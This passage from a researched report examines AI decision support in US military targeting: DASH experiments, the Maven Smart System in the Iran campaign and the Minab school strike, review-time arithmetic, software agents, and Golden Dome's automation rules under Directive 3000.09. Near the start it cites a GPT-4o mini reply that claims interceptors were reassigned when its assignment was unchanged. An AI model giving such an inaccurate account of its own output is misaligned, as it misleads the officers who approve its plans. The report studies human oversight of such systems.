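The test was easy because it had equal numbers of interceptors and targets, a case the Hungarian method solves exactly and almost instantly. The first assignment came from either the Hungarian method or a random draw, and the model was prompted to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. If the Hungarian method supplied the first assignment, the model could have succeeded by repeating it. The study is also weak evidence of what a language model could do today, because current models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini.

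The model's explanations raise a more serious concern for anyone who has to approve its plans. A sample reply in the paper describes interceptors 4 and 8 as reassigned, but the assignment above that sentence is identical to the previous one. An officer who read only the explanation would think the plan had changed. People also still had to decide how much each site mattered, since the prompt included priorities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three sites. Only the trade-off between those priorities and everything else had moved into the model, replacing a formula that an engineer could read.

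### The DASH experiments

The Army's FIRESTORM program recommended weapons at Project Convergence in 2020. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which compared such software with air battle managers doing the same work. Air battle managers direct aircraft and other weapons from a control centre. The Air Force divides their work into 52 decisions, and each DASH experiment focused on one of them.

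The second experiment, in Las Vegas in July 2025, focused on "match effectors", the decision about which available weapon system would best destroy an identified target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write software for it. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), when a task arrived, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from it. The options included Navy destroyers, Army missile defence batteries, satellites and cyberattacks as well as aircraft.

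Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who served on the team that ran the experiments, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while human crews took 16 minutes to produce three. That is 120 times as fast per task, or 400 times as fast per option. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also gives the figure of 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, told DefenseScoop that the recommendations came 16 times as fast. Officials did not explain the difference between these figures, so it is much more certain that the software was faster than how much faster it was.

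The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A battle manager reading all of one program's solutions in that hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice the software's ranking determines which ones a person considers. Ohlund said that the software ranked them according to the commander's intent and the changing situation, which means someone had to put that intent into a form the software could use.

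Many of the options were unusable. According to the Department of War, the software was about as accurate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, and correcting a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If each option independently has a 70 per cent chance of being valid, a list of ten has a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one invalid option. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being valid, that risk is 65 per cent.

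General Claude's example of a bad option was an infrared weapon recommended for a cloudy day, when its sensor would not work properly. In the formula, the software had the wrong pᵢⱼ. Suppose that cloud cuts weapon A's chance against target 2 in the worked example from 0.8 to 0.1, but nobody updates the software. It would still recommend A for target 2 and calculate that 4 points of value would remain, when the true figure would be 11. Sending A to target 1 would leave 9. General Claude expected later versions to account for such factors, but said that a person would have to check the options "for the foreseeable future".

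Some battle managers would have had difficulty spotting errors in the software's suggestions. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the software suggested weapons from other services that he would not have considered, which was the purpose of the exercise. But he said he lacked the training to make full use of them.

The third experiment, in September 2025, required complete plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force account, reports that software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

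The comparison favours the software. The 97 per cent figure comes from the best of seven programs. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the company behind it had first standardised all the data, corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form that its program could process. The organisers also deliberately put the human crews under stress, which affected only their side of the comparison. They added the weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include it. Even so, the difference is large, and a commander's staff in a real battle would also be tired and overloaded.

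If crews under pressure write valid plans only half the time, they may also struggle to judge the software's plans before approving them. Recognising a bad plan is usually easier than writing a good one, but neither official account reports how often the operators caught one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point, which suggests at least some operators were checking and revising them.

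In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of program. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third built a full plan around each match. One captain said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task had taken a week earlier (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Linking programs can also compound their errors. If each of the three is right 90 per cent of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, only about 73 per cent of the final plans are sound. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

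### The decisions left to people

With pairing software, people exercise much of their judgement about what to attack before the battle, when they enter the values, kill probabilities and restrictions. Kill probabilities are less objective than they seem. If a missile has hit 8 of 10 test drones, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent, and an enemy aircraft will not behave like a drone. Whoever enters 0.8 is judging how far the tests apply.

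*Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (Das, 2019) describes an older system, a simulated air defence that ran without human intervention. Experts wrote rules for ranking threats by their range, speed, altitude and other features. There were 1,215 possible combinations, so the experts covered only some of them and the program filled in the rest. Users also entered a "conflict level" from 0 (peace) to 1 (full-scale war). This single setting changed how the program classified the intent of every aircraft that appeared afterwards.

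The hardest value to set is the harm of attacking the wrong target. The standard formula has no place for it, because it assumes that every target is hostile and that destroying one is never a bad thing. One could extend it by replacing V with

qV − (1 − q)H

where q is the probability that the target is hostile and H is the harm of destroying a friendly or civilian one. If V is 10, H is 1,000 and q is 98 per cent, the result is 9.8 − 20 = −10.2, so the software would hold fire. But if the track seems to be heading for an aircraft carrier and V is therefore 60, the result is 58.8 − 20 = 38.8, and the software would recommend firing at the same doubtful track.

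A commander who finds that unacceptable can instead enter a restriction that applies however high V is, such as forbidding any shot at a track that is less than 99 per cent likely to be hostile. This reduces the risk of shooting down an airliner but protects the carrier less well than the formula does. The choice is moral and political as much as technical. It is easier to debate openly in peacetime than during an attack, but at that stage nobody knows the circumstances in which it will apply.

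During the battle, a person's part in choosing a weapon is limited to approving or rejecting a recommendation. Ohlund expects that part to shrink further. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says that with a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person then makes "some final decisions". The term usually means that the system fires unless a supervisor stops it. Ohlund's definition may still require a person to approve every attack, but he doesn't specify which decisions he means by "some".

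Approval does not have to be rushed. In the 2026 experiment, five or six tasks in 50 to 60 minutes left about ten minutes for each. The battle managers could only prepare options for space and cyber weapons, because other commanders held the authority to use them. Ohlund compared the software to a staff officer who prepares choices for a general. The general then depends on two earlier selections, one by the software and one by the battle manager.

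A useful display would show how much the inputs must change before the recommendation changes. In the worked example with both targets worth 10, sending A to target 2 is still the best choice if A's chance of destroying it is above 0.3. An officer who suspects that the true figure is 0.6 can accept the advice without confirming the figure, but one who sees thick cloud and knows that A has an infrared sensor should reject it.

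The software largely frees battle managers from looking up which units are available, comparing their ranges and fuel by hand, and building each combination themselves. That work gave crews practice in judging whether a weapon suited a target, a skill they will need to catch the software's mistakes. People also no longer reject the poorer options themselves, because nobody looks at those near the bottom of a list of 300.

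Set-up tasks can recur during a fight. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH experiment in which the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running. Someone then has to turn the new rule into a restriction that the software can apply. If this takes five minutes, a program as fast as the fastest ones in July 2025 will produce about 500 options under the old rule in that time.

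## AI-supported targeting in operations, 2023 to 2026

While the Air Force was testing pairing software in the DASH experiments, American headquarters were already using a similar program, the Maven Smart System, in their daily work. Palantir builds it for the Pentagon. It is a decision-support system, which proposes targets, weapons or plans for a person to accept or reject. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, without much success. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every combatant command had licences for it by early 2026.

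### From a detection to an order

JADC2's planners wanted to connect any sensor to the best available shooter, and Maven does something like this for the staff of a headquarters. Two accounts describe how: CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, and Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), for which researchers watched soldiers and programmers work on the system. Together they give this sequence:

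1. Satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports enter the system. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision programs search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft, guns or other weapons that could attack the target, using such factors as distance, fuel and time to strike, and a user picks one.
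5. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. The order goes out, and the staff watch the result through the same sensors.

The analyst's check in the third step matters because the programs make many mistakes. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data quoted by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to show how well the current programs perform. The soldiers in Probasco's study noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it.

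How the order reaches the weapon depends on the weapon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that for artillery, once a person approves, Maven automatically sends the target and the fire order to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the Army and Marine Corps use to direct their guns and rockets. Planned air strikes normally follow a 72-hour cycle that ends in a written order for all the day's flights, and planners have done much of the target-list work in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose similar software for that cycle and mention a possible link to the system that controls Tomahawk cruise missiles.

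Maven sends a crew a location and an order, whereas CEC used radar data from moments earlier to guide a missile in flight. Maven can use a years-old photograph of a building, because the building's position will still be accurate even if its use has changed.

Language models came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would offer Claude, a model made by Anthropic, on classified networks. Such models can answer analysts' questions, summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections. CSIS cites an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, as saying that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

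### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from Probasco's paper, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using it in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regarded the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history, and it "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The corps developed and practised with Maven in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

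The comparison is therefore between an exercise and a war. Probasco writes that the smaller cell matched the older one's "performance" but does not define the word there, so it could mean the number of targets, the time per target or something else. The comparison also does not show that the 20 people identified targets as accurately. The two staff counts may also cover different kinds of work. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, and their engineers are presumably not among the 20. The date is uncertain too, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the result in 2022, while CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

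A large saving in labour is still plausible, because so much of the old work was clerical. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine systems. Army leaders hoped to go much further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to attack it. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

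### The operations against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS says American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. In a sworn declaration quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Stanley said the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons.

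These statements show that the campaign used AI routinely, but not that AI discovered 1,000 targets in a day. Much of the list was probably older than the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes target lists the military compiled over decades and says that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Accounts of Claude's role also conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An analyst might call such a point a suggestion or a target, and the difference is whether anyone has judged it hostile yet.

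Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the AI systems involved. In April he said that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

Cooper's claim is plausible and fits the way Maven handles approvals, but it covers only the authorisation of a strike. An officer who approves a strike may be relying on a program's label, its ranking of weapons, and a colleague's decision years earlier to put the building on a list. Cooper also said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but he did not say how long officers took to make their final decisions.

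### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts the toll at at least 175 and cites two American officials who said that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. AP (2026) reported that by early July the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor published its findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress to publish them.

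The school was on a site that the military had listed as a Revolutionary Guard compound. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Later reports, also from unnamed sources, added details:

- Years before the strike an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note. Officers missed it because the relevant systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
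- Officials ignored repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence again, three sources told CNN, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.
- CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that commanders had held off for months on ordering a normal part of such an inquiry. In the version carried by Egypt Independent, an official said that the failures went back years and had several layers.

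AI's role is less clear. The military used Maven in the campaign, and The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Albergotti's unnamed sources, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said in March that people were at fault, but this was an early account and not an official finding. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked the Pentagon how far it had used AI in the strikes. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer said that the attack exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. None of this establishes whether Maven ranked the school, displayed it with an old label or had no part in its selection.

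Lawfare published an argument that the problem is how the Pentagon chooses and checks targets, not whether AI was in the kill chain. Its examples include an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan, before today's language models, that killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Albergotti argues that AI could have helped at Minab, because comparing old and new satellite images would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Both arguments are persuasive about the original error, which people could have made and corrected without AI.

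Faster targeting can still increase the number of deaths from such errors. In a hypothetical campaign, analysts can recheck 200 old entries on a target list each day. If the force attacks 100 of those targets a day, the analysts can recheck each one first. But if better software lets the force attack 1,000 a day, at least 800 of the strikes will rely on entries that nobody has rechecked, even if the software never makes a mistake.

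### What a reviewer can check in 14 minutes

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and that a team of 20 people, each working a 12-hour shift, reviews them all. The time available for each proposal is

(20 × 12 × 60) / 1,000 = 14.4 person-minutes

With 2,000 people, it would be 1,440 person-minutes, or 24 hours of one person's work. These figures show how much checking the smaller team could do alone. They do not describe the Iran campaign, where thousands of people had spent years building the lists.

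The 14.4 minutes is a maximum, because it leaves out meals, briefings and handovers. If two people have to check each proposal separately, each person has 7.2 minutes per proposal. If one military lawyer is on duty at all times and has to see every proposal, the lawyer has 86 seconds for each.

In 14 minutes an analyst could look at the newest image, note its date, compare it with an older one, check a list of protected sites and search for the address. That might have been enough at Minab if the analyst had current images and some reason to look. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a closer comparison by computer vision. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison in this case.

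In fourteen minutes, an officer cannot watch who enters a building over a day or get an answer from an analyst at another agency who has gone home. An officer who needs to do either must set the target aside, and may be reluctant to do so while hundreds more are waiting.

A team can use its time better by sorting cases. If it spends four minutes on each of 900 that appear clear, it has 108 minutes for each of the other 100. The danger is that the team may wrongly judge a case to be clear. A building looks clear if it has been on an approved list for years, with precise coordinates and no recent contrary report, and the school at Minab may have looked like that.

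In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written at the Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a software controller to decide which AI detections analysts need to inspect. They worry that detections will pile up faster than analysts can inspect them. The controller would let a detection skip inspection if the AI's confidence was high enough for the level of risk the commander had accepted. A person would still authorise every attack.

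In a hypothetical case, 700 of the 1,000 detections pass automatically and the team has 48 minutes for each of the other 300. If 2 per cent of the 700 are wrong, 14 mistaken targets reach the authorising officer without review by an analyst, and the officer can no longer assume that a colleague has checked each image. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images, such as a half-hidden vehicle in winter when the training images showed exposed vehicles in summer. Their scheme also measures confidence that an object is present, which helps little when a building on the target list is still there but has become a school.

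### Whether approval becomes a formality

Witnesses discussed human control of AI-supported targeting on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who approves a recommendation often lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that a compressed kill chain makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement.

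Their concern is partly about automation bias. Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to decision-support systems, along with action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. In targeting, the two biases can reinforce each other because the system's output is usually a proposal to attack.

Deference to machines varied across the experiments. Participants in the face-matching experiments overruled some correct advice, while CSBA's players rarely questioned the Controller's plans. Neither group was reviewing real targets. Small changes in reviewers' behaviour would still matter at Maven's scale. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers grow more trusting, catching five errors instead of eight, the number of mistaken strikes rises from two to five.

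Supporters of the software reply that the old process left very little time for judgement. Colonel Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts had spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command had left much of its information unused because it had too few analysts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that keeping several copies of a target list in spreadsheets creates version errors, which can lead to attacks on civilians or friendly troops.

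This is a strong reply, but it depends on how commanders use the time they save. By Cukor's figures, an analyst who spends 100 minutes on a target uses 97 to gather information and 3 to think about it. Suppose software cuts the gathering to seven minutes. The analyst could then think about that target for 93 minutes, or process ten targets in 100 minutes and still think about each for only three. A tenfold increase in targets, like the one CSIS reports for the first day in Iran, would use up all the time saved unless more people did the analysis. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. That may be true of each decision, but CSIS offers no measurement of errors.

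Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. The distinction works well for a weapon that fires by itself but is harder to apply to a program that selects which 50 of 5,000 detections an officer will see, because the officer controls every attack but not which detections the program leaves out.

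The Pentagon could test whether approval has become a formality by having auditors place known mistakes in the queue during exercises and record how many the reviewers reject and how long each review takes. Reviewers with 14 minutes could also identify a building before seeing the software's label, as the West Point cadets did with an aircraft. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that besides asking how autonomous a system is, policymakers should ask how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

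### Software agents

Software agents, a newer type of program, would take over more of the steps between a commander's question and a proposed attack. An agent, usually built around a language model, receives a goal, runs other programs to pursue it and uses their results to choose what to do next. In June 2026, Tucker (2026) reported on one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, and on continuing concerns about the power and governance of agents.

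Maven already has some AI agent features. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe an "Agent Studio" for building assistants with access to a unit's information. In March 2026 the company gave an example in which drone sensors sent their detections to an agent, which recommended what to do next.

With the earlier tools, a person usually connects the steps. An analyst confirms the yellow box, asks for a list of weapons, and picks one. If a commander instead asks an agent for ways to stop missile launches from a district, the agent might choose which reports to read, discard some as too old, decide which buildings matter, call the pairing program, and return three options. The commander still approves one, but the agent has already made several choices about identification. If it left out a report that one building was a school, the commander might not be able to tell from the three options.

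A commander would therefore need a record of which reports the agent used and which it rejected, with their dates. Developers could also require the agent to wait for an analyst's confirmation before requesting weapons. This would preserve the check in Maven's third step, though it would slow the process somewhat. Chapa warned that statistical AI can give very different answers after small changes in its inputs. With an agent that answers in seconds, staff can easily check for this by asking the same question in several ways and looking closely at any target that appears in only some of the answers.

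The model inside an agent may also change. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Palantir says its software can work with different models. Even if the interface stays the same, a new model may discard different reports, so a unit would have to repeat its tests before relying on the agent again.

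## Golden Dome and the rules for automatic engagement

Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States began in 2025, again applies the sensor-to-shooter idea to air and missile defence. Like APL's CEC and the Army's IBCS, it is designed for use against objects in flight that sensors can measure. These are easier to identify than the targets analysts looked for with Maven, since few civilian objects resemble an intercontinental missile.

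CEC protected a group of ships, while Golden Dome is meant to protect a whole country and will have some of its sensors and its first interceptors in orbit. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, expect a large attack to involve hundreds of launches, many of them within reach of several interceptors. Software would have to solve the weapon-target assignment problem within seconds, for far more weapons and targets than any ship's crew has faced. Twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototype space-based interceptors by 2028. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports a projected budget of $180 billion for the whole shield, and independent estimates exceed $1 trillion.

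### The software and its first tests

The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's design. Officials describe a mix of existing and new systems from several services, linked by command-and-control software that General Michael Guetlein, the head of the programme, has called its "secret sauce". A consortium of nine companies is guiding development of the command-and-control network.

Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the first two large tests were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and shooters, over the largest ranges the military had ever used for the purpose. One took place in June 2026 at White Sands, where the Air Force and Army had tried out ABMS and IBCS. Guetlein called the tests very promising, but neither officer gave results, so it is not publicly known how well the software distinguished real missiles from decoys or how quickly it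 assigned interceptors. Gibson planned bigger tests over the following year, but in August they still depended on money that Congress had not approved.

Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the software "could migrate" to American forces deployed overseas. That would change the identification problem, because controllers know about most of the aircraft over the United States, while a battery near a war zone may have allied jets returning through the same airspace as incoming missiles.

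AI software may also need new training data when it is used in a new region. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition had been trained on pictures of Afghanistan. It was of little use in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion, until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data.

### Who turns up the automation

At a conference on 14 September 2026, Guetlein said the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Aegis crews have had a similar choice since the 1980s, but a captain makes it for one ship, while Golden Dome's setting could govern interceptors passing over other countries.

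Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme and agree that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time available. They object that Guetlein described a slider without settling who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then take on its own, and which it must refuse. They also ask what it should do with a track that might be a launch or debris, and what happens once an enemy learns what moves the slider.

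Letting software decide that the threat has accelerated would be fast but easy to exploit. If the system switched to automatic engagement after counting 20 launches, an enemy could fire 20 cheap rockets to make it waste interceptors, or launch 19 missiles at a time to keep it waiting for human approval.

If a commander decides when to switch the system to automatic engagement, he or she has to do so before an attack, because the system would still be at its slowest setting if the attack came as a surprise. The commander would be acting on intelligence about a crisis, perhaps days ahead. The system might then stay automatic while other countries kept testing missiles and launching satellites, and a rival who noticed the change might take it as a sign that the United States was about to strike.

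The second question is easier to answer because the setting can vary by target. Commanders could write doctrine statements like those of an Aegis cruiser, but for a whole country, allowing automatic shots at ballistic missiles heading for the United States while requiring approval for anything that might have a crew.

Gopalaswamy and Dant want such rules written and rehearsed long before they are needed. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can issue a public warning within seconds of a radar detection, without human involvement, and has practised on thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because a false warning sends people to a shelter unnecessarily, while a false shot from orbit might destroy another nuclear power's satellite launcher.

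Gopalaswamy and Dant also complain that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not yet "the decision", meaning the rules, a model for rehearsing them and tests to prove them. The software consortium and the 2026 tests suggest that this is a little too harsh, although Gibson spoke about software and links, not about rules for when the system may fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant write from an industry point of view and want integration contractors to do this work, so they are not neutral, but their examples of past failures are persuasive. In January 2024 an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. Eleven months later, Gettysburg's crew made the opposite mistake and shot down a friendly aircraft.

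### Seconds in the boost phase

The decision is most hurried in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when a missile's engines are still burning. The exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys. A space-based interceptor of the type Gopalaswamy and Dant describe can hit the missile only during this phase, and only if its orbit has brought it close enough. The time left for a decision is

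t = B − D − F − M

where B is how long the engines burn, D is the time from ignition until the sensors have a track good enough to fire on, F is the interceptor's flight time, and M is a safety margin before the engines stop.

The design is unpublished, so the numbers in this example are assumed. The engines burn for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 seconds, and the margin is 10 seconds. An interceptor 600 kilometres away, averaging 6 kilometres per second, takes 100 seconds to arrive. That leaves an officer 25 seconds to notice the alert, read the display, ask any questions and send the order. If the engines burned for 240 seconds, the officer would have 85 seconds. If the nearest interceptor were 900 kilometres away, its flight would take 150 seconds, and even an instant decision would be too late.

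The longer the officer takes to decide, the more interceptors the country needs. Each second shortens the distance from which an interceptor can arrive in time by 6 kilometres. The area one interceptor covers shrinks with the square of that distance, so more of them must be in orbit to keep one within range. The table uses the same assumptions and ignores complications such as the shape of the orbits and the time an interceptor takes to accelerate.

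| Time for the decision | Reach of one interceptor | Interceptors needed, compared with an instant decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 750 km | 1.00 |
| 5 seconds | 720 km | 1.09 |
| 10 seconds | 690 km | 1.18 |
| 25 seconds | 600 km | 1.56 |
| 60 seconds | 390 km | 3.70 |

Allowing five seconds for human judgement would thus require about 9 per cent more interceptors, and allowing a full minute would require nearly four times as many. The time a person has to decide therefore depends partly on spending, and a government that says there is no time for a human decision may have chosen not to buy the extra interceptors that would allow one.

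Money helps much less if many missiles are launched at once. One officer with 25 seconds to approve shots at 100 missiles separately would have a quarter of a second for each. Giving each missile five seconds would take 20 officers working in parallel, and none of them would see the whole attack. A single approval for the whole salvo would give one officer the full 25 seconds. That officer would judge whether the country was under attack, and software would assign interceptors to missiles.

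Even 25 seconds may be too short to answer that question. While a missile is still accelerating, nobody can calculate exactly where it will land, and a rocket carrying a satellite can look much the same at first. If an officer holds fire, later layers of interceptors planned for Golden Dome could still stop the missile, since an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. They would face a harder target, because the warheads and decoys would have separated by then. Hesitation therefore does the least harm when the later layers have interceptors to spare, and the most harm in the very large attack for which Guetlein wants automation.

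### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop, and supervised autonomous weapons with having a human on the loop.

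The directive counts a "particular flight of enemy aircraft" as a specific group, but not a type of aircraft. By the same reasoning, Golden Dome would remain semi-autonomous if an officer approved shots at 40 missiles that had just left one base, but would be autonomous if it followed a standing rule to shoot at any missile of a certain type. Approving a whole salvo could therefore count as having a human in the loop, even if nobody had looked at each missile.

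The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both kinds of system but does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment where a weapon operates. This lets one policy cover both a ship's gun and a drone, but it also makes a violation hard to prove.

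The directive requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commanders intend, and that it will stop or request operator input if it cannot.

Supervised systems can skip this senior review if they select and engage "materiel targets" in local defence of installations or vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks". They must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgement.

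A ship's Phalanx gun fits this exemption easily, but Golden Dome's orbital interceptors may not. The directive allows the weapon to be somewhere other than the installation it defends, but it is a stretch to call an interceptor over another continent "local defence" or a whole country an installation. An operator must also be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which would require a way to divert or disable an interceptor during its 100 seconds of flight. If the exemption does not apply, the automatic mode needs senior review and approval, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need.

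Golden Dome also shows a weakness in rules that focus on weapons. An interceptor might only fly to a target that the command-and-control software has selected. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would bring such software clearly within the policy.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks a rapid update would pose to American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new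 version, though it may have issued one internally.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomy into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft does not bind the Pentagon unless Congress passes it. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what that requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would have DOT&E check that autonomous weapons work against realistic enemies, in a year when the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

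### What should count as human control

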